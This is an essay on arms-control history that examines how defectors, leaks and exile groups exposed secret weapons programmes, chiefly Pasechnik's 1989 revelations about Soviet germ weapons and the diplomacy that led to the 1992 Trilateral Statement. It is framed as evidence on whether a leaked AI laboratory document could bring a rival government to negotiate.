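# Defectors, leaks and weapons talks: what past revelations changed, and whether a leaked AI laboratory document could bring a rival to negotiate

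## How secret weapons programmes come to light, and how to tell whether it mattered

Several secret weapons programmes have come to light because someone with inside knowledge talked. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona plant, told a London newspaper about the bomb programme there. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet microbiologist, described his country's germ weapons to the British government. In 2002 an Iranian exile group told reporters about a hidden nuclear site at Natanz. Diplomatic talks followed the disclosures about the Soviet Union and Iran, but not the one about Israel.

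When negotiations follow an insider's disclosure, the order of events does not show that the disclosure caused them. The other government may already have known the secret. Talks may also have been coming anyway because of money, war or a change of leader, in which case the disclosure may have changed only what the two sides discussed. Some people now claim that a leaked document from a leading AI laboratory, like the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, could bring a rival government to negotiate. The older cases are the closest available evidence for judging that claim.

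### Who talks, and who hears first

A revelation is the disclosure of a secret programme or danger by any route. Some come from accidents or intelligence briefings, but in the best-known cases a person or group chose to disclose the secret.

A defector is an insider who leaves for another state and tells its government what he knows. That government hears the information privately and decides whether to share it. A leak is the unauthorised or accidental release of internal information, usually to the press, and a leaker is someone who does this deliberately. A leak reaches everyone at once, including governments the leaker would not have chosen to tell. Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose conduct they think is wrong or illegal. The term describes their motive, so they may go first to a parliamentary committee, an international agency or a journalist. Exile groups are political organisations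 that oppose a government from abroad and pass on what sources inside the country tell them, often at a press conference. Their members are seldom insiders, and they want the exposure to damage that government, so a listener has to judge both the source and the group.

These labels overlap. The same person can be a whistleblower by motive and a leaker by method, and a defector may publish a memoir ten years later. When tracing a revelation's effects, who heard the secret first matters more than how the source is labelled, because the first audience has the most control over who learns it next.

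Whatever the route, the exposed government is the one whose secret, or whose company's secret, comes out. An informed government is a rival or other outside government that learns it. There can be several informed governments, and they may learn the secret years apart.

A government that discovers another state's violation does not always make it public. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this choice a "disclosure dilemma". Revealing a violation brings "incrimination benefits", such as support for sanctions or pressure on the violator, but also "adaptation costs", because the violator learns how it was detected and closes the gap. An early draft of the book's theory chapter illustrates both sides with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles, the United States rallied opinion and cast doubt on Moscow's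 word. In March 1963 the Director of Central Intelligence circulated a damage assessment which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help to organise a joint response, but they kept quiet.

A government that learns of a programme from a defector need not fear losing him as a source, because he is already out of his home country's reach. It may still worry about his former colleagues and about other sources who confirmed his story.

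A government with evidence of a secret programme can also take a middle course between silence and publicity by passing the evidence in confidence to an international organisation, which checks it and publishes only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) applies the argument to nuclear intelligence. However, governments can share evidence selectively and so steer an agency's attention towards their adversaries.

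### Private knowledge and common knowledge

Publishing a secret can matter even when the governments concerned already know it. Suppose the army of a country called Arven has built a banned weapon in a tunnel, and neighbouring Belmor has had a photograph of it for two years. Arven's generals suspect this but cannot be sure, and Belmor's foreign minister goes on signing trade agreements with them. At this stage, Belmor has private knowledge. Then Belmor's ambassador presents the photograph at Arven's foreign ministry in a démarche, a formal protest or request from one government to another. Each government now knows that the other knows, but Belmor's parliament and allies are still unaware, and the two ministries can let the matter drop. Later, a lorry driver sends the same picture to a newspaper. Belmor's government learns nothing new, but its legislators ask what the minister will do, its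 allies ask why he never told them, and Arven knows that he has to give them an answer.

The last stage is common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact and knows that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, in which each person knows the fact but may think that nobody else does. Strictly defined, common knowledge has infinitely many levels (I know that you know that I know, and so on), but diplomacy rarely needs more than two or three.

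An old puzzle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that announcing a fact everyone already knows can change what people do. In the smallest version, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see only the other's face, so each knows that at least one face is messy. The cook announces this and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each diner then reasons, "If my face were clean, she would have seen no sauce, realised that her own face was messy, and wiped it. She didn't, so mine must be messy too." At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move.

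Similarly, a government can ignore a secret unnoticed while the secret is private, but once the secret is public, others can see that the government has chosen to do nothing and can interpret that choice.

Still, common knowledge does not force anyone to act. In *Secret Wars*, a study of covert intervention, Carson examines what ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* calls "open secrets", interventions that everybody knows about but even enemies decline to acknowledge because they fear escalation. Lawfare's review of the book recalls that the United States detected Soviet pilots in combat and kept Moscow's secret until a wave of declassification half a century later. The wording of a disclosure also matters. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, the psychologist Pinker argues that blunt statements create common knowledge and polite euphemisms do not. This helps to explain deliberate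 ambiguity, the policy of neither confirming nor denying that one has a weapon. A rival may be confident enough that the weapon exists to be cautious, while friendly governments have no official statement that would oblige them to respond.

Public information is therefore not quite the same as common knowledge. A démarche, or formal diplomatic message, can create common knowledge between two governments while the rest of the world knows nothing, and a newspaper story that no official will confirm can leave governments some room to pretend they don't know.

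### What the treaties could detect

The effect of a revelation also depends on what the exposed government had promised and on who had the right to check. The main cases involve a treaty with no inspectors, a treaty whose inspectors could see only some of the relevant activity, or no treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. It has no inspection system. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the text does not contain the word "verification" (the means of checking that parties keep an agreement), and that each party has relied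 on its own resources to judge whether the others comply.

This was deliberate. Britain, which wrote the early drafts, had said in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible for biological weapons. Living agents reproduce, so inspectors cannot count them like warheads or weigh them like plutonium, and the equipment that grows a pathogen for a weapon also grows one for a vaccine. Britain proposed substitutes, such as having the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used such weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union weakened them. The final treaty kept only a duty to consult (Article V) and a right to complain to the Security Council (Article VI), where each permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

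Parties have seldom used these procedures, and the results have been inconclusive. In 1997 Cuba used the consultation process to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban potato fields, and the meeting ended without a verdict. UNIDIR reported in 2019 that nobody had yet asked the Security Council to investigate a breach. But between March and the end of May 2022, Russia took allegations about Ukraine and the United States to the Council three times, according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute.

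Attempts to add inspections to the convention failed. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in the early 1990s, but negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 (Revill, 2023, *Verifying the BWC*). Parties agreed in 2022 to return to the subject in a working group running from 2023 to 2026. The convention's support unit had four staff in 2023, and the unit and the treaty's meetings together cost about $2.1 million that year; the nuclear inspectorate's verification budget in 2022 was $164.3 million. Revill expects that even with a verification regime, evidence of a violation would often fall well short of courtroom proof, and governments would have to make a political judgement based partly on intelligence. Insiders can therefore matter a great deal in this field, because someone who worked in a fermenter hall can say what the fermenters were for, which a satellite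 photograph would not show.

Nuclear weapons come under a different system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members accept safeguards, the declarations and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For decades, inspectors could visit only the sites and materials that a government had declared, and then only certain areas, as NTI (2021), a Washington research group, explains. Iraq and North Korea exploited this gap in the early 1990s. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can also look for undeclared work. The model text dates from 15 May 1997, and signing is voluntary,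 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol.

Under the older rules, a revelation could name a place that inspectors had no routine reason to visit and give the agency grounds to ask about it. But no inspectorate existed to receive a revelation about Soviet germ weapons.

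Israel never joined the NPT, so a revelation about an Israeli bomb exposed no breach of that treaty, and other governments had no treaty procedure to invoke. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel, like India and Pakistan, has placed some civil nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards through agreements that cover only those facilities.

### Telling cause from coincidence

The claim that a revelation led to talks can mean three things. The revelation may have started negotiations that would not otherwise have happened. It may have changed the terms of negotiations that were already under way or likely, for instance by putting a new site on the agenda or ruling out a flat denial. Or it may only have publicised a dispute, while the governments carried on as before. Accounts of famous defections often claim the first when the evidence supports only the second.

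Four questions help to sort these revelations. The first is what the informed government already knew. If its analysts had the outline, the disclosure added detail, confidence or publicity, which may still be very important. It also matters who knew, because analysts may suspect that a programme exists when the prime minister is not convinced.

The telling sign that a revelation mattered is a specific later act that uses the new information, such as a démarche that cites it or a request to visit a building that nobody had named before. A quick response is further evidence, but a gap of half a year does not rule out a defector as the cause, because intelligence officers may question him for months before ministers hear a firm conclusion. After five years, too much else will have happened to attribute a change to him.

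New leaders, economic collapse, a war in a neighbouring country, a treaty already in draft or a second source reporting the same thing could each explain why talks followed a revelation. It is hard to judge whether the talks would have happened at that time without the revelation.

Later accounts by the people who decided to negotiate are the best evidence of why they did so, but most witnesses have a stake in the story. Intelligence services like to credit their own defectors, defectors have books to sell, and officials of the exposed government prefer to say that they acted freely. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the witness's own interest or when people from both sides give the same account.

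The violations that become public may also be a biased sample, because a state that detects one can choose to hide it. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a 2018 article by Carnegie and Carson, models a state that enforces a rule and knows that a second state has secretly broken it, while a third state does not know. If the enforcer reveals the breach and has enough leverage, the violator may return to compliance. If its leverage is weak, the third state learns that violators get away with it, or that it has a newly armed neighbour, and may break the rule as well. The model therefore predicts that enforcers will publicise violations they think they can reverse and hide the rest. Declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation fit this prediction, as officials obscured other states' programmes when they judged them irreversible and likely to spread.

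Counting the revelations that led to talks probably overstates the effect of publicity. A government that knew about a secret programme and chose to reveal it probably did so because it already expected pressure to work, so the talks that followed owe something to that leverage as well as to the publicity. Leaks and exile groups' press conferences are a fairer test because the informed government did not choose the moment, although the leaker or the group did. The literature is also skewed, because writers on arms control return to disclosures that preceded a treaty or a summit and overlook those that led nowhere unless they were as spectacular as Vanunu's.

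## A secret told to one government: Pasechnik and Soviet germ weapons, 1989 to 1991

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary states, responsible with Britain and the United States for looking after the treaty, but it broke the treaty from the start. Late in 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government created in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise.

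### Biopreparat and its cover

Biopreparat ran research institutes, along with factories that stood idle in peacetime and could start production if war approached. Its four main institutes were in Leningrad, at Obolensk and Lyubuchany south of Moscow, and at Koltsovo in Siberia. The Defence Ministry also had its own closed laboratories, and the ministries of agriculture and health had related programmes. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague*, from early 1993, put Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999) put it at 40,000, and the whole system's at about 70,000. Both 1999 figures came from Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992.

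According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the cover story had several layers. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Some employees were told that they were doing defensive research, which the BWC allows. Only people with the highest clearance learned that the purpose was attack, and at Koltsovo they were 30 of the 4,200 staff. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported its entry into force without printing the articles that ban the weapons and order their destruction. But Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only an infant could have failed to see what the work was for.

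Western governments had suspected a programme for years, particularly since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet, described disease agents that the agency believed the Soviet Union had developed for war. Newsweek reported that in 1986 the agency named an island in the Aral Sea as a test site, but no diplomatic protest followed.

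Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid to late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", he said, but lacked detail about the weapons themselves. Academics had cast doubt on earlier allegations about Sverdlovsk and about Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the intelligence staffs had been criticised a good deal. Ministers would not accuse a superpower of cheating on a treaty without being very sure. The analysts therefore had difficulty both in getting evidence and in persuading their own governments.

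### The director of a Leningrad institute

Vladimir Pasechnik was unusually well placed to help. He had trained as a physicist, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet authorities gave him his own institute, the Institute of Especially Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. He recruited 400 scientists, according to Pearce Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). He also sat on a committee of Biopreparat's institute heads, so he knew about work well beyond his own laboratories.

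Mark Urban, a British journalist who interviewed Pasechnik for *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), reported that he worked out the programme's aims from top-secret papers that crossed his desk. Pasechnik learned only after defecting that a treaty forbade the work. He told Urban that he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) adds that he had at first accepted the work as a way of keeping up with the Americans, and had later tried to move his institute into medical research.

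Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. Newsweek and Urban, both writing in 1993, said he did so during a trip to Britain. According to The Times, he was travelling in France when he slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British embassy in Paris, and officials then took him to London.

Davis remembers that his heart sank when he read the first message about the new arrival. Analysts had argued about whether a Soviet programme would be tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a war by striking the enemy's homeland. Pasechnik's information pointed to a large strategic element. Over the following months he described a network that stretched across the Soviet Union and had run without a break since the early 1970s. He also said that Biopreparat's five-year plan for the second half of the 1980s had made developing new weapons a priority. In those years Western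 governments were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader, on many other issues.

According to Wright, little was known about Pasechnik in the West, and British officials at first treated his information with caution. Davis and specialists from other fields questioned him over several months, wrote papers that went up through Whitehall to the prime minister, and brought in American colleagues very early. The CIA condensed the debriefings into a summary of about ten pages. Most of what is public about this process comes from Davis, who had believed in a large programme before Pasechnik arrived and welcomed the confirmation. Pasechnik's claims were not physically checked until the site visits of 1991, and a second insider's account came only when Alibek defected in 1992.

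Meanwhile the two governments told nobody else. When President George Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, he did not mention biological weapons.

### Moscow prepares its answer

Soviet officials could guess what Pasechnik was telling the British. Some of their internal papers survive because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, kept copies. The American journalist David Hoffman used them in his book *The Dead Hand*, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, posted translations with Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

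In a note of 19 December 1989, an official reported that participants in a high-level discussion had decided to keep to the old story that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected strongly. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose any information on the subject.

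This quarrel took place four months before London or Washington confronted Moscow with Pasechnik's evidence. Hoffman thinks it arose because officials were preparing for questions after the defection. The papers deal mainly with Sverdlovsk, which foreigners and Soviet citizens were already asking about, so the connection with Pasechnik is plausible but indirect. The defence establishment won, and the Foreign Ministry went into the coming talks without permission to concede anything.

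### The private protest

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche. Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was one of the officials who received them. According to Bessmertnykh's notes, the ambassadors said they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme. CISSM summarises the rest of the message as an offer to settle the matter without public discussion.

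Newsweek put the protest in April, Leitenberg in mid-March and CISSM on 15 May. Hoffman's date is the most reliable, because he had the notes of a man who was in the room and a letter that the protest prompted the next day. Davis recalled that Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had authorised the protest by April, which may explain Newsweek's date.

Gorbachev had asked for the letter of 15 May. It came from Lev Zaikov, the member of the Politburo (the party's top decision-making body) who oversaw the arms industry. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. But Zaikov did tell Gorbachev that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had 12 biological weapon "recipes" and the means to use them. According to CISSM, he also falsely claimed that the Americans were doing the same.

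Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev knew before that day. Hoffman finds his earlier role unclear. Leitenberg thinks the Politburo's papers prove Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme, but adds that the military habitually lied to him. CISSM lists Gorbachev as one of only four people who "know everything", alongside Yazov, Zaikov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. After 15 May, however, Gorbachev could not honestly deny that the Soviet Union had developed germ weapons.

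Ordinary diplomacy continued, and on 16 May the CPSU Politburo (1990) approved instructions for talks in Moscow with James Baker, the US secretary of state. The next day Shevardnadze took Baker to see the monastery at Zagorsk. In the limousine, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a short paper on what Washington knew. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so", but that he would check. Years later, Baker told PBS that American officials had probably begun raising the matter in late 1990 or early 1991, several months later than the documents show.

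Bush raised the Soviet germ weapons programme with Gorbachev in private at Camp David on 2 June, and Thatcher raised it with him that month too. A senior American official told Newsweek that the two leaders did not want to embarrass Gorbachev but warned him that they would go public if they had to. Gorbachev admitted nothing but promised to question those in charge. According to CISSM, he later told the Americans that the Soviet Union had no such weapons but that he had heard the United States did. If the Soviet records and Gorbachev's book are reliable, Bush weakened his accusation by repeatedly saying that he was not sure.

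Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. On 27 and 30 July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write the answer, which Shevardnadze delivered to Baker in Irkutsk on 1 August. In their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), they first stressed that the state's reputation and prestige were at issue, then wrote: "We have no biological weapons." The Soviet side also offered to let American specialists visit the facilities named in Baker's memo before the end of the year and see for themselves. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the meeting as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is "always unproductive".

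Others in the Foreign Ministry knew they were being asked to pass on false statements. Biopreparat and the arms-industry commission drafted the reply to the May démarche, and Alibek wrote in his memoir that when he brought it to Karpov, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true". The remark fits Karpov's failed attempt at openness in January, though Alibek is the only witness to the remark.

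By Leitenberg's count, Bush, Thatcher, and their foreign ministers, ambassadors and other officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. None of these approaches produced an admission.

### Four institutes in two weeks

The pressure did produce access. After a long negotiation, a small British and American team that included Davis flew to the Soviet Union in January 1991 and spent two weeks visiting Biopreparat's four main institutes. The itinerary did not include the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

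The Soviet hosts used up time with long speeches, allowed no video, and took any photographs themselves. At an immunology institute the visitors noticed a guard room with weapons on the wall, which Davis thought odd for a civilian laboratory. At Obolensk they were shown a large steel test chamber with no working light. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and let go only after some minutes, with an interpreter's help. The inner door of the chamber had heavy dents, which Davis took as evidence of explosive tests. His hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly.

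The tour of Koltsovo stopped when the visitors asked about the institute's virus research. Davis and his group waited in a room for about an hour. He assumed their hosts were telephoning senior colleagues to ask what to say. Edward Lacey, who led the American side, reported to Washington that the team had seen "a lot of empty labs" and women washing bottles, but few senior scientists. The team also asked to meet General Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, but he was always too busy, during this visit and for years afterwards.

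The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, as Hoffman notes, but they had no conclusive proof. They had expected to find a weapons programme, and everything they saw had an innocent explanation, even if a weak one. Biopreparat was already short of money by 1989, which might partly explain the empty laboratories. The best evidence of concealment was the behaviour of the hosts, who knew exactly which rooms and questions were dangerous. In that limited sense the visits supported Pasechnik, whose account had told the team what to look for.

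In September 1991, shortly after hardliners had tried to overthrow him, Gorbachev again denied the programme to John Major, Thatcher's successor. An American who was briefed on the meeting told Newsweek that Major practically shouted back, "We've got the goods on you!" The magazine also reported that Gorbachev decided a few weeks later to end the programme, and Alibek credited Pasechnik's revelations with prompting the decision. But the work continued after Gorbachev fell from power in December.

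A Soviet delegation made the return visit that December. The Americans showed it their former weapons sites, including Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and described their abandoned programme in detail that Davis said was new even to British and American specialists. Washington and London hoped the Soviets would be as frank. Alibek was one of the visitors, and *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books, says Kalinin had told him to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever he saw. He found none. Davis believed that the tour convinced some of the delegation, but others reported that the Americans could have the old plant running again within months, which he called nonsense. Britain had opposed reciprocal visits from the start, according to CISSM, and the exchange gave Soviet officials who wanted to keep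 their programme an argument for doing so.

### What Pasechnik's evidence added

Washington and Moscow were discussing biological weapons before Pasechnik defected. In July 1988 Washington asked about the Sverdlovsk outbreak and a nearby military laboratory. Moscow answered in August, corrected its answer in December and asked in turn for details of American laboratories that worked for the Pentagon. On 16 May 1989, five months before the defection, an assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called in a first secretary from the Soviet embassy to deliver the American response. Washington asked for more information about the Sverdlovsk laboratory and proposed that the two sides exchange lists of scientific papers that certain of their laboratories had published in 1988. The text is in a US State Department cable, *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention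 (BWC)* (1989), later released with some passages withheld.

American and Soviet scientists were also discussing biological weapons control. On 6 October 1989 a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences (1989) met Soviet colleagues in Moscow, and the next day it visited a military medical institute in Leningrad, Pasechnik's city. He defected about three weeks later.

Pasechnik cannot have started this dialogue, but he changed it greatly. In the message of May 1989, a mid-ranking official asked an embassy secretary about one laboratory and did not mention Biopreparat. A year later two ambassadors jointly accused the Soviet Union of running a large secret programme, and within three weeks the presidents were arguing about it at Camp David. American officials could now name a list of institutes. The Soviet offer of August 1990 applied to the facilities in Baker's memo, and the CIA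 material behind the American papers came from Pasechnik's debriefings. The offer is therefore a specific later act that can be traced to what he revealed.

Other explanations for the escalation are weak, because nearly everything else that happened between the two démarches gave Western leaders reasons to keep quiet. Germany was reuniting, Gorbachev was losing control at home, and Bush badly wanted his cooperation. Without a witness they believed, Bush and Thatcher would have had little reason to pick this quarrel in the spring of 1990. The gap of more than six months is also easy to explain, because Davis and his colleagues spent much of it debriefing Pasechnik.

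Gorbachev's wider policies help explain why Moscow offered visits at all. Soviet leaders had made openness a theme of their arms control diplomacy, and the American message of May 1989 had appealed to it. According to CISSM, the Politburo had been discussing the germ weapons programme since November 1986, because the negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty made foreign inspections seem likely. It set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment that filled the weapons. The military won repeated extensions, and destruction took place between 1989 and 1991. Pasechnik did not prompt this decision, which came three years before he left Leningrad. The plan also left untouched the advanced research that he had described and that Soviet negotiators were still denying after the visits.

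### The price of keeping quiet

Bush and Thatcher had strong reasons for discretion. When Baker arrived in May 1990, he found Gorbachev "less a man in control than an embattled leader", as Matlock put it in a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020). The most contentious issue at the summit that followed was whether a united Germany could belong to NATO. Washington and Moscow were also negotiating cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and in conventional forces in Europe. A senior American official complained to Newsweek that top Soviet leaders were lying to Washington while it was trying to conclude a treaty with them.

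Bush and Thatcher kept quiet because they expected to end the breach privately and feared that a scandal would bring down the man best placed to end it. Neither of the motives for silence that Carnegie and Carson emphasise explains this choice well, since Pasechnik was already safe in Britain and the two leaders did not think the breach irreversible.

But the secrecy also made denial easier. After the démarche, each of the three governments knew that the others knew about the weapons. As Davis said of his hosts in 1991, "They knew that we knew that this was rubbish", but they kept up the denials because no legislature or ally was asking Gorbachev to explain himself. The Western threat to go public probably also lost force, since Soviet officials could see how much Washington needed their president, and each month without publicity made the threat less credible.

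Publicity might have failed too. American officials had accused Moscow over Sverdlovsk for a decade, and had protested formally six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, without success. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC and détente. Pasechnik could have made a public accusation much harder to dismiss, because he had run one of the programme's institutes. But the accusation might also have strengthened the hardliners around Gorbachev, who was leaning towards them by late 1990. The New York Review of Books notes that Kryuchkov, who helped to lead the coup attempt of August 1991, had apparently been willing to trade the programme away a year earlier, so the hardliners were not united in defending it.

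The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, in Urban's article. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia's new president had admitted that the programme was real.

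## From admission to agreement: Yeltsin, the Trilateral Statement and Alibek

Boris Yeltsin became president of Russia in 1991, when it was still a Soviet republic. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Russia took over its duties as a depositary of the BWC, along with the germ weapons laboratories on Russian soil. Yeltsin soon admitted what Gorbachev had refused to admit. According to the US State Department's annual report on treaty compliance (2025), he confirmed on 11 April 1992 that a Soviet germ weapons programme had existed.

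On the same day Yeltsin issued a decree on biological weapons. According to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russian officials later told American and British diplomats that the decree affirmed that Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations under the convention and declared illegal any biological programme that violated it. The decree also made a presidential committee responsible for carrying out the convention in Russia. The convention had already banned such programmes since 1975, but the decree gave officials a presidential order against work that the party leadership had secretly approved.

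### Why Moscow changed its answer

Western governments had kept up the pressure during the change of government. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit to suspect sites in the three countries, described the episode in a chapter of the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC. He believed the Western effort encouraged Yeltsin's admission and influenced his decision to drop a Soviet reservation to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and germ weapons. Under the reservation, Moscow had kept the right to retaliate in kind.

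Some of the pressure was public. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Washington accused Moscow of violating the BWC in a 1990 compliance report to Congress and again at a 1991 conference of the treaty's members. The general accusation was therefore already old, and Bush and Thatcher had kept secret only Pasechnik and his evidence.

But similar pressure had drawn only denials from Gorbachev, so the change of leader probably explains the timing better. Yeltsin could blame the programme on a state that no longer existed, whereas Gorbachev would have had to withdraw his own assurances to the American and British governments. Kelly thought an investigation of the Soviet programme would have been inconceivable earlier. Pasechnik's evidence had made the Soviet denials hard to defend, but Moscow admitted the programme only after the government changed.

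Aid may also have encouraged Russia to be open. The economy was in steep decline, and the American Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid to reduce the danger from Russia's weapons complex. Washington could withhold this money, and its refusal in April 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC hampered the programme. There is less evidence that aid prompted the admission ten years earlier. Most Western assistance dealt with nuclear weapons, according to NTI, and Kelly noted that the three governments never took up the parts of their 1992 agreement that would have benefited Russia, such as converting weapons facilities to civilian use.

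### A protest about one institute

After the decree, London and Washington received new information that prohibited work was continuing. On 22 August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the US deputy secretary of state, made a démarche to Moscow. Kelly says it followed "further defector information" about non-compliance and about the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad, which Pasechnik had directed.

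Less than three weeks later, on 10 and 11 September, senior officials of the three governments met in Moscow. Frank Wisner, an under secretary of state, led the American delegation; Paul Lever of the Foreign Office led the British; and Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Russians. On 14 September, Washington published the result, which historians call the Trilateral Statement or the Trilateral Agreement.

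One part of the Statement can be traced directly to the August protest. It recorded that Yeltsin had ordered an investigation of the St Petersburg institute "in response to concerns raised by the United States and the United Kingdom". Judged by whether a specific act followed, the new defector information did influence Russian policy, although the order concerned only one institute.

### What the Statement contained

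The three governments first confirmed their commitment to the BWC and agreed that biological weapons had no place in their armed forces. The Russian delegation then listed the steps it said its government had already taken.

The first step was Yeltsin's decree. The delegation also confirmed that Russia had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental lines for producing biological agents and closed its testing facility. Russia had cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50 per cent and the funding of military biological research by 30 per cent. The Defence Ministry had dissolved the department that ran the offensive programme and created another for defence against radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Russia had also sent the United Nations a declaration under an information exchange that the BWC's members agreed in 1991. Its Form F covers past offensive and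 defensive work since 1946. Yeltsin had ordered the St Petersburg investigation, with foreign experts invited and a public report to follow. The Russian parliament had recommended legislation to enforce the treaty.

The Americans and British recorded these claims without endorsing them. The figures for staff and money are hard to interpret because the Statement gave no starting numbers. The remaining half of the staff might have been doing lawful defensive research or continuing the old programme. A government running out of money might have made the same cuts without intending to disarm.

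Russia then agreed to four further steps:

- It would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, "in order to remove ambiguities". Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make audio and video recordings, subject to agreed rules protecting commercial information. After the first visits to Russia, there would be comparable visits to American and British sites.
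- On request, it would supply information about the dismantling it had done so far.
- It would clarify its Form F declaration.
- It would invite prominent independent scientists to take part in investigations of compliance.

For military biological facilities, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups that would "address" reciprocal visits. The groups would also consider how to monitor compliance and how to test the monitoring methods, and would examine whether any facility had equipment or capacity that its stated purpose did not justify. Their other subjects were cooperation on defence against germ weapons, investment in converting weapons plants, a confidential exchange about past offensive programmes, regular public reports on biological research and long-term exchanges of scientists.

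Russia had agreed only to discuss the military visits, but Richard Boucher, the State Department spokesman, mentioned them so prominently when he announced the result that a quick reader might have thought Russia had accepted them.

The Statement was a political undertaking with no provision for ratification, no timetable, and no procedure for dealing with a refusal. Russia's legal duty to give up germ weapons came only from the BWC. The concession on non-military sites was still remarkable by earlier standards, but it covered the less important half of the programme. NTI notes that the Defence Ministry had controlled the stockpiles and the main peacetime production plants.

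### Visits in both directions

The inquiry in St Petersburg came first, from 18 to 21 November 1992. A commission of senior Russian academics was meant to examine the institute while American and British experts observed, but in practice the foreign experts asked the questions and the academics watched. The commission concluded that nothing untoward was going on at the time. According to Kelly, the foreign experts were deeply frustrated by the work continuing at the institute and by the superficial inquiry.

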